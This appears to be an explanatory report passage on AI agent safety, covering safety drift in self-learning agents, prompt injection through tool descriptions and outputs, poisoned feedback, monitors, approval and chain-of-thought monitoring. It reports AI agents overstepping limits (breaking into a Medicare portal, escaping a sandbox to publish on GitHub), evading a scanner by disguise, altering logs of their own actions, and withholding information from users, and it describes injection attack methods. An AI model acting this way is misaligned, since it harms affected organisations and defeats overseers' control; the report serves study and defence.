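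Shao and colleagues also think that agents treat past successes as rules when they should treat them as examples. Gemini-2.5-Pro's response to the gunshot fits this explanation well, because the justification for its advice was almost entirely past ratings. They also suggest that because developers add safety training late, its effect is shallow and later training can easily override it. That could explain the effects of changing a model's weights, but not why a model with unchanged weights refuses less when someone adds memories to its prompt.

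Adding refusals to an agent's memory should help if their absence is part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested this by including 50 harmful tasks in the agents' experience and controlling whether the memories showed the agent completing them, refusing them, or both. When the memories showed only completed tasks, the agent became steadily less safe. Including refusals, with or without completed tasks, prevented much of this decline. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them too. An agent doesn't learn from either kind of example how to tell a harmful request from a similar harmless one.

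### How far the repairs went

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each part of the agent. The table shows each result alongside the agent's safety before learning, where they measured it.

| Part and measure | Before learning | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
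| Memory: unsafe decisions with ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside tools: refusals by Qwen3-235B | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

**Safety training afterwards.** A short round of extra training to repair the model's weights, using 1,000 pairs of answers with one safer than the other, restored 13 of the 18 safe answers the model had lost on HarmBench. But this model had the smallest loss on that test, and the paper doesn't report the same repair for the coding models that had almost stopped refusing malware requests. Someone would also have to repeat the training whenever the agent learned something new.

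Filtering the training data may not be enough either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that one large model's rate of dishonesty under pressure rose by about 30 percentage points even when wrong medical answers made up only 1% of its otherwise clean training data.

The researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it should decide for itself. This barely affected the coding agent's ordinary work, and it still solved 60% of its software problems. But refusals had fallen by 45 points, and the warning restored only 12.5 of them. About half of the decisions in the ratings test were still unsafe.

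**Vetting outside tools.** Asking an agent to check a project's safety before adopting it made the largest difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from catching 2.7% of malicious projects to catching 68.5%, and Qwen3-235B improved by about as much. Gemini still missed nearly a third. If an agent that catches 69% of malicious projects considers four of them, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one about 77% of the time.

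Even this rate may overstate the agent's safety. The automated judge checked whether the agent had noticed a security problem or built in any security measures, which is a looser standard than refusing the project. The test also included only malicious projects, so it doesn't measure how many safe ones a suspicious agent would reject.

**A safer selection step.** The researchers told the workflow's selection step to avoid harmful answers, but the system's refusal rate reached only 13.1%. A single attempt produces a refusal about 36% of the time, and the system would have refused at least that often if the selection step had chosen a refusal whenever one was available. It must therefore often have kept choosing code over refusals. This fix also required someone to find the faulty step first, and further optimisation could create another.

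*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also found that initially well-behaved agents drifted towards self-interested strategies when those strategies earned higher rewards. Safety training based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection against this drift.

Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues published at major conferences in 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist some of these effects, as GPT-5 did better than the others in the ratings test. However, general ability isn't a reliable guide to resistance, since Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the most capable models in that test, did worst. The finding about harmless memories has the broadest support, because Zhao and colleagues saw it in every model they tested. The workflow result comes from one model and one optimised workflow and needs independent replication.

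### Using the same loop to improve safety

Learning doesn't have to make an agent less safe. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's experience to improve both its safety and its work. It first improves the instructions and stored skills around the model, then trains the model to use them. Two of the researchers also worked on the misevolution study.

The software runs the agent on a set of tasks, records where it behaved unsafely or failed, and proposes a change to one component, such as a single skill. It then tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. If J is the average reward, the software keeps the change only if

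J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ

where δ is the smallest improvement that counts. The change must also pass a separate check that safety, performance on harmless tasks and the quality of execution haven't got worse. The software stores every accepted change as a new version, so a developer can reverse it.

In the second stage, the model learns to imitate attempts that were both safe and useful, and then trains with reinforcement learning on a reward that covers both. The update rule still optimizes the score u, but u now includes safety.

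Mao and colleagues report the following results for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in web pages, files or tool results can mislead an agent, and AgentHarm tests how an agent responds to directly harmful requests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 2.37% | 0.79% |
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 59.79% | 61.86% |
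| AgentHarm: harm score (lower is better) | 56.45 | 12.27 |
| AgentHarm: refusals | 28.98% | 83.83% |

The AgentHarm result is more impressive, because attacks on AgentDojo rarely succeeded even before training. The two-point gain on harmless tasks could be chance, but at least the agent didn't become safer by giving up on its work. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks may not reveal all unnecessary refusals, however, because the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues found would show most clearly on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

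*SafeEvolve* also depends on people knowing what harm to look for. The researchers designed the tasks, so they could write rule-based checks for whether a particular attack succeeded. A company's live agent would encounter harms that nobody had written a check for, and the method could then accept a change that made those harms more likely.

Other work also suggests that memory can support safety. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the EchoSafe system uses stored reflections to adjust its safety decisions to the situation. EchoSafe works with images as well as text, so the finding may not apply well to text-only agents. *When Should Agents Remember?* (November 2026) describes a method that tests each proposed memory before storing it, by looking for cases in which the new lesson would be wrong or would damage something the agent already does well. The paper reports fewer unsafe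 updates and less damage to earlier skills than with the alternatives it tested. This kind of check might have stopped the service agent from learning to give refunds to everyone, if one of the test cases had been a customer who didn't deserve one.

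## What can an outside tool or model do to the agent that calls it?

An agent can become harmful without an attacker, but attackers can also influence it through the tools and models it calls. The controller reads descriptions and outputs that other people wrote, and it acts with its user's permissions, so anyone who controls that text may be able to misuse the user's email, files or accounts.

### One channel for data and instructions

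A controller's prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and any tool outputs. The LLM processes all of it as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection* is text in a tool's output or description that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the CV, the LLM may follow the instruction.

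David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. An LLM only predicts the next token and doesn't separate instructions from data, so he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He recommends treating the LLM as a "confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

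Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A supplier runs an MCP server, which sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions and returns the tools' outputs. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed.

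### Descriptions written to win selection

Controllers can favour certain models without anyone intending it. A supplier can also create a preference on purpose, because the supplier usually writes the description that the controller reads. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, even though the tool was unchanged.

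*ToolTweak* (2025) used LLMs to rewrite the name and description of one of several competing tools. Random choice would have selected it 20% of the time. An agent based on DeepSeek chose it about 60% of the time on average, and agents based on Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20% to 40%. A supplier might do this only to sell more calls, but the chosen tool also receives the user's data, and its output goes into the controller's prompt.

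Reading a tool's description may not reveal that it manipulates the agent's choice. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker who has no access to the target agent but can test descriptions on another LLM until they sound natural and work. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that wording can influence the choice without containing any instruction, whereas most defences against prompt injection look for suspicious instructions or departures from the task.

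Crude manipulation seems to have been rare in public server directories. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four of them and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, five of which seem to have been careless rather than malicious. But such a search could easily miss a manipulative description that reads naturally.

### Outputs that carry instructions

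*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, the largest recent test of prompt injection that also required attackers to hide the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

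Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

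Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be able to try more often, and in the study the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. One family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so using different models in one system may give less protection than it seems to.

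Newer models vary widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, lists results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition.

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
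| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

If the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol about 38% of the time. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that repeated attacks keep failing in some situations, although repetition still helps the attacker a great deal.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The result is strong but comes from the model's developer, and even if the scenarios are independent, a true attack success rate of about 2% could produce it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about LLM security, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible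 damage, since thousands of failed attempts don't rule out a better attack.

Other tests found much higher rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Zou, Lin and colleagues, analyzes an earlier competition with 22 models. Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026), an LLM judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check flagged 15.4%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, attacks and definitions of success differ.

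An agent may also complete the user's task even when an attack succeeds. *INFUSE* reports that GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and often carried out the injected instructions as if they were a necessary step. An outcome reward that checks only the user's task would therefore give full reward to many compromised runs, and training could reinforce the agent's tendency to follow injected instructions.

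Such attacks have also occurred outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a security company's report of malicious agent instructions on a customer's computer. The company says it stopped the attack before it did significant damage.

### Components that change after approval

A tool can change after a user approves it. The NSA warns that a trusted MCP server can often change its abilities or the data it uses without asking for approval again, and that users often don't find out. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the agent's software typically doesn't recheck an approved tool's full definition before each call. If the tool's name stays the same, the user may never see another approval request.

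The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description during installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The agent already had access to both servers, so the attack didn't require breaking into the trusted one. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced a description change after approval on a standard server and found that the protocol didn't signal the change.

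These demonstrations don't show how often such changes happen or succeed. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested 414 live MCP servers for security flaws, notes that the work formally defining this attack had no large-scale data. The closest recent count comes from Ox Security, which sells security products and examined about 542,000 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

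At most 18% turned malicious while Ox was watching, so components that are malicious from the start may be the more common danger. But 67% of the servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where outsiders can't verify the code, so Ox may have missed some changes.

A component can also become dangerous because nobody updates it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have remembered the server's name from its training data. Glow Labs, which did the research, looked only at sessions involving abandoned servers, so the 98% doesn't apply to all coding sessions. Four serious flaws in the servers have no fix because the maintainers had stopped supporting them. In one session, the agent looked up a package,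 read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

### False feedback

An attacker can also target what the agent learns later. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes on the answers. Training a model on this feedback could make it accept invented facts, write less secure code, or repeat false financial news.

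So far, poisoned feedback of this kind seems to have worked only in the laboratory. An attack on a deployed system is plausible because companies do train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that learned from "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Its developers kept adversarial examples in the data. If honest users reacted to 1,000 of a chatbot's million messages, a group that added 100 false reactions would supply about 9% of all the reactions. Meta's training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which could limit the damage.

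Some developers are more cautious about user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found users' reactions too biased to use directly as a reward, partly because people often give a thumbs-up when a conversation ends with pleasantries. Its developers used these reactions only to help rank possible training examples. False votes could teach a controller to prefer one supplier's expert model, although Hillel and colleagues didn't test that.

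### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

The system may do harm even if each expert model behaves well, because an expert often receives only its own part of the request. Suppose someone wants to steal passwords from a company's staff. One expert writes a notice about a new payroll system, another designs a login page, and a third lists employees from public websites. Each task looks ordinary, so an expert that would have refused the whole plan may help with its part. The controller therefore has to detect the harmful purpose.

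Trust between agents creates a related problem. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others. In these attacks, one agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it on as ordinary work. The next agent obeys because the request came from inside the system, although it might have rejected the same request from outside. Google fixed a flaw, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, that could have let such requests reach internal services. Another researcher, Markus Vervier, regards these attacks as a form of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack.

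Private data can leak without any attack. A user who uploads a photograph of a medical letter for translation may know which company runs the controller, but not which companies run the image-repair and translation models. A system like Fugu may not reveal them afterwards. The NSA warns that an agent's software can share too much information with separate MCP servers. Sending each expert less text reduces the exposure but increases the risk of leaving out something the expert needs.

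### Defences and their cost

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. David C recommends a simple version, in which an LLM processing someone's text has no more privileges than that person. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it still holds when an injection succeeds. But an agent under this rule could not read a customer's email and then issue the refund the customer was owed. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

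Neither David C nor the NSA measures how much useful work such limits prevent, but a hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 emails a day, 300 of which require a privileged tool, and ten contain an attack aimed at such a tool. With the restriction, a person has to approve 300 actions a day. Without it, if the one-attempt rates in the table held in real use, one attack would succeed about every 50 days against Opus 5 and about every three days against GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval is probably worth requiring if the tool transfers money, but not if it only labels emails.

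**Separating untrusted data from instructions** can be as simple as marking the outside text, which makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep outside text from controlling what the agent does. For example, a controller could write its plan from the user's request alone, then let tool outputs supply values such as a date but not add new calls. Such a controller would be less flexible, because it couldn't change its plan when a tool failed. Training the model to resist injections may limit the agent less, since SafeEvolve reduced successful injections without reducing the number of harmless tasks its small model completed.

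**Signed and pinned versions** help guard against changes made to a tool after the operator approves it. A digital signature shows who published the tool's definition and whether anyone has altered it since. With pinning, the agent accepts only the approved version, so any change needs new approval. Neither helps if the tool was malicious from the start, and pinning a tool's description doesn't stop the supplier from changing the code on its own server. Pinning can also leave a known flaw in place if the operator delays a security update.

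**Vetted catalogues** reduce the number of bad choices. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* detected vulnerabilities in 1.2% of entries in the best of its four directories and 4.44% in the worst. Ten entries picked at random would include at least one vulnerable entry about 11% of the time with the best directory and 36% with the worst. A short, checked internal list should carry less risk, though checking takes someone's time and the list leaves out some tools. The restriction may not make the controller less useful, since Nielsen and colleagues found that a shorter list helped GPT-5.

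Operators can't rely on the protocol to provide these protections. MCP's largest revision appeared in July 2026, after the NSA's guidance. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves more responsibility for security onto the developers who connect agents to tools.

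## How can people check what the agent does during a task?

People can approve an agent's risky actions in advance, use software to monitor for suspicious ones, read the reasoning the controller writes, or limit what the agent can do. The first three methods work only on activity that is visible to people or their software, and less is visible when a controller passes work to models that other companies run.

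### What an overseer can see

| Part of the trajectory | What it can reveal | When it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's chain of thought | The reasons it gives for a step | When the supplier returns only a summary, or the controller writes no reasoning, like TRINITY's |
| Its instructions to expert models | What it asked each expert to do, and with what information | When the delegation happens inside someone else's product |
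| Tool calls | The exact function and inputs | Rarely, if the operator's own software makes the calls |
| Outputs | What each tool or expert returned | Rarely, but an output may not show how the expert produced it |
| An expert model's own reasoning | Why the expert gave that answer | Usually, if another company runs the expert |
| Routing behind a single address | Which model did the work | Often, since the caller sees only one service |

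The controller's instructions to experts are especially useful to check, because the controller has to describe the work before an expert can do it, even if it leaves its reasons out of its chain of thought. If the controller has divided a harmful plan into ordinary-looking parts, a person or program has to read the instructions together to notice the plan.

A supplier's service can also contain its own controller. For example, if an operator sends a text to a translation service that forwards it to a third company, the operator's records show only the translation service. Customers of Fugu Ultra seem to be in this position.

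### A log that shows who did what

Suppose a customer-service agent sends one customer another customer's address. The controller may have confused the two people, an expert model may have mixed up their messages, or a tool may have returned the wrong record. An attacker may also have hidden an instruction in an email. To tell these apart afterwards, an investigator needs a log that contains at least:

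- the person whose request started the task, and the permissions the agent had;
- the exact version of the controller, its prompt, and any memories the software added;
- the full input and output of every call, with the time, the model or tool that answered, and the earlier step that led to the call;
- each tool's description as the controller saw it, since the supplier may have changed it since;
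- every request for approval, what the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer decided;
- every alarm, and what someone did about it;
- the state of any database entry before and after the agent changed it.

The link to the earlier step is most useful when several experts work at once, because the investigator can use it to trace the wrong address back to the first output that contained that address. A list of times would show only which calls happened before the mistake.

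Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents altered records of their own actions. The controller's summary can help a reader find the right part of a long log, but it isn't independent evidence of what happened.

Complete logs contain whatever private data the agent handled, so the operator has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. They also grow far too long for anyone to read in full.

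### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had records of a serious incident in June 2026 but took almost two months to discover it. One of its internal agents was researching public spending on medicines in a test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament.

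| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
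| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

During the 83-day delay, Services Australia couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI couldn't count on Services Australia to notice the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without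 the company's email.

Searching old records was also expensive. In October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a month of review would cost about US$15 million. The review covered much more than the Medicare case, and OpenAI had already told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

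OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the breach. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even when it has only partial information.

OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in an unintended way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon credited this monitoring when OpenAI told New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is a single case described by the company itself, but 48 hours is much faster than the earlier 83 days.

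In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an official review. The government will require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control, and The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it will also set up an AI safety regulator. The announcement gave no deadlines or penalties, according to Infobae. A reporting rule could have removed most of the 29 days between discovery and notification, but it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, since OpenAI had to notice the breach before it could report it.

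### Human approval

Some actions should happen only after a person approves them. The software can hold the agent's call, show it to a reviewer, and run it only if the reviewer accepts. A company might require approval for refunds, deletions and messages to outsiders, but let searches run without it.

When an action requires approval, someone with the authority to refuse it makes the decision. The reviewer may also have information that the controller lacks, for instance that the customer has already complained twice about the same order. If the action turns out badly, people can check the log to see who approved it and on what information.

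Reviewing approval requests takes time. If a controller sends 300 requests a day, reviewing them takes five hours at one minute each. At five seconds each, it takes 25 minutes, but nobody can compare a refund with the original order in five seconds. And if one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one only about every three days. Someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, so reviewers can slip into approving requests without checking them.

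A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped checking carefully, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all the agent's requests if nearly all of them are sound. An operator can learn more by mixing in test requests that are clearly wrong and that the software will never carry out. A reviewer who rejects only 5 of 20 test requests is probably approving most of the harmful real requests too.

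Reviewers also need to see the tool call itself. A controller that has followed an instruction hidden in an email may describe the resulting payment as "refund for damaged item", and a reviewer who sees only that description has no reason to object. Reviewers would have a better chance of spotting the problem if they could see the amount, the receiving account and the email that led to the request.

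This affects who is responsible. A reviewer who gets five seconds and a one-line summary is responsible mostly in name, and whoever designed the process should take much of the blame. When nobody reviews an action, the organisation that runs the agent is responsible. No person approved the Medicare break-in, but Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government also had a task force examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

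**Asking for help.** A person can also help before there is anything to approve. Ge and colleagues listed human-in-the-loop agents as future work for OpenAGI. In one form, the controller asks a human expert a question, much as it would call an expert model. With the damaged photograph, it could ask the user what colour the player's shirt was, which none of the available models can recover. If the agent only sought approval, a reviewer might accept a fluent German answer without knowing that the colour was a guess.

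But the controller has to recognise when it needs help, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence doesn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Training also affects how often the controller asks. A reward that penalises time would discourage questions to slow human experts. Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many questions because the reward used to train it was flawed.

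### A million actions, ten of them harmful

People can't review every action of a busy agent, so operators use a monitor, which is a program (often another LLM) that checks each action and raises an alarm if the action looks harmful. Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare.

Suppose a controller takes a million actions and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

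true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

People therefore receive about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real, or one in 112. In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

A perfect catch rate would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 109 alarms, about one in 12 of them real. For rare harms, the false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the catch rate to whether people can use the monitor.

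Many monitors can give each action a suspicion score, so people can review the highest-scoring alarms first. Suppose eight of the nine real alarms are among the 100 with the highest scores. Reviewers who stop after those 100 do a tenth of the work and miss only one more harmful action than if they had checked every alarm. Ranking doesn't help if the scores don't separate real alarms from false ones, because the top 100 will then contain only about one real alarm.

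The other option is to have a slower, more expensive monitor check only the 1,009 alarms, using more of the surrounding record. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 8 real alarms and 50 false ones remain. The table assumes that a person needs five minutes per alarm.

| What people review | Alarms | Real alarms | Harmful actions missed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
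| Every alarm from the first monitor | 1,009 | 9 | 1 | 84 hours |
| The 100 highest-ranked alarms | 100 | 8 | 2 | 8 hours |
| Alarms that the second monitor confirms | 58 | 8 | 2 | 5 hours |

As with any checker, a copy of the same LLM would help little here, since it might confirm nearly all 1,000 false alarms. Each method also misses one more harmful action than a full review. For bank transfers, it would make more sense to hold the payment and do the extra reviewing.

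False alarms also interrupt work if each one pauses the agent. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with 50 actions has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption, and a task with 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. A monitor that suits a short customer-service task could therefore make an agent that works for days almost unusable.

### Watching the whole sequence

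Checking actions one at a time can also miss harmful sequences in which each action looks acceptable. An agent might have permission to read a customer list, compress a file and send an email, but doing all three in a row could leak the list.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour by an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. The company's earlier evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour. In one case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the scanner no longer recognised them. It openly described the disguise to the user and in its reasoning.

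OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as the work went on.

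To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the model may have behaved differently in the reruns. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that could have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but a similar command might do damage next time. OpenAI also doesn't report how often users let a session continue after an alert, or how often they were right to. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since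 tuned the system to interrupt less, which fits the arithmetic for long tasks.

Sequence monitoring is harder when a controller spreads its work over several companies' models. Each company sees only the calls to its own models, so only the operator can reconstruct the full sequence, and only if the log links the calls.

In September OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to its customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing power. For internal use, the company monitors complete trajectories, including the chain of thought.

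### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. A monitor that read the long-running model's reasoning could have found an explicit plan to get around the scanner. The actions alone might have looked like a series of failed attempts.

Researchers have warned that this advantage may not last. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper that described monitoring the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Training, for instance, can change what a model writes.

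Written reasoning has already become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by The Stack. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

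This finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside harmless-looking text. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks.

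If the monitor depends on the chain of thought, fewer flags may not mean less misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of those cases. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught at half that rate. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, but a developer can't tell from the flags alone which is right. The developer needs to test separately how much the monitor misses, and repeat those tests for each new model.

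Future designs could make the problem worse. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model pass its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

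A controller's chain of thought also covers only part of the system, because the expert models do their own reasoning, often on another company's computers. An operator who monitors the chain of thought therefore needs to monitor actions too, and OpenAI concludes that developers need other ways to audit alignment.

### Limits on permissions, spending and irreversible steps

A limit restricts harm even when every monitor misses it. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50 each without approval. An attacker who controls it for a day could still have it issue 1,000 refunds and take $50,000. If the payment software also enforces a daily total of $500, the company can lose at most $500 a day that way. The daily total matters more than the limit on each refund, for the same reason that a sequence monitor detects more than a check on single actions.

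Operators can also apply least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions each task needs. An agent that only reports on orders can work with a read-only copy of the order database. If an agent sometimes has to cancel an order, the software can grant permission for that order and withdraw it when the task ends. This takes more work to set up than one permanent account with broad access.

Software can make some actions easier to reverse. It can keep deleted files for a week, save earlier versions of database entries, or hold outgoing emails for an hour. The delay has to be longer than people take to respond to an alarm. If reviewers usually take three hours, holding an email for one hour gives little protection.

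Other actions leave no such opportunity. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to the messaging service Slack. After trying for about an hour, the model found a weakness in its isolated environment and published the results on GitHub instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Publication, payments to strangers and messages to customers are therefore good candidates for human approval, even if that makes the agent slower.

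A limit also depends on the software that enforces it, and in both the GitHub and Medicare cases the agent found a way past a restriction. Repeated attempts after a refusal should therefore set off an alarm, even if each attempt fails. But an agent also has to retry when a tool is briefly unavailable, and error messages don't always show whether the tool is down or the agent lacks permission to use it. Operators who run their own tools can fix this by giving refusals a distinct code that the monitor recognises and the agent can't change.

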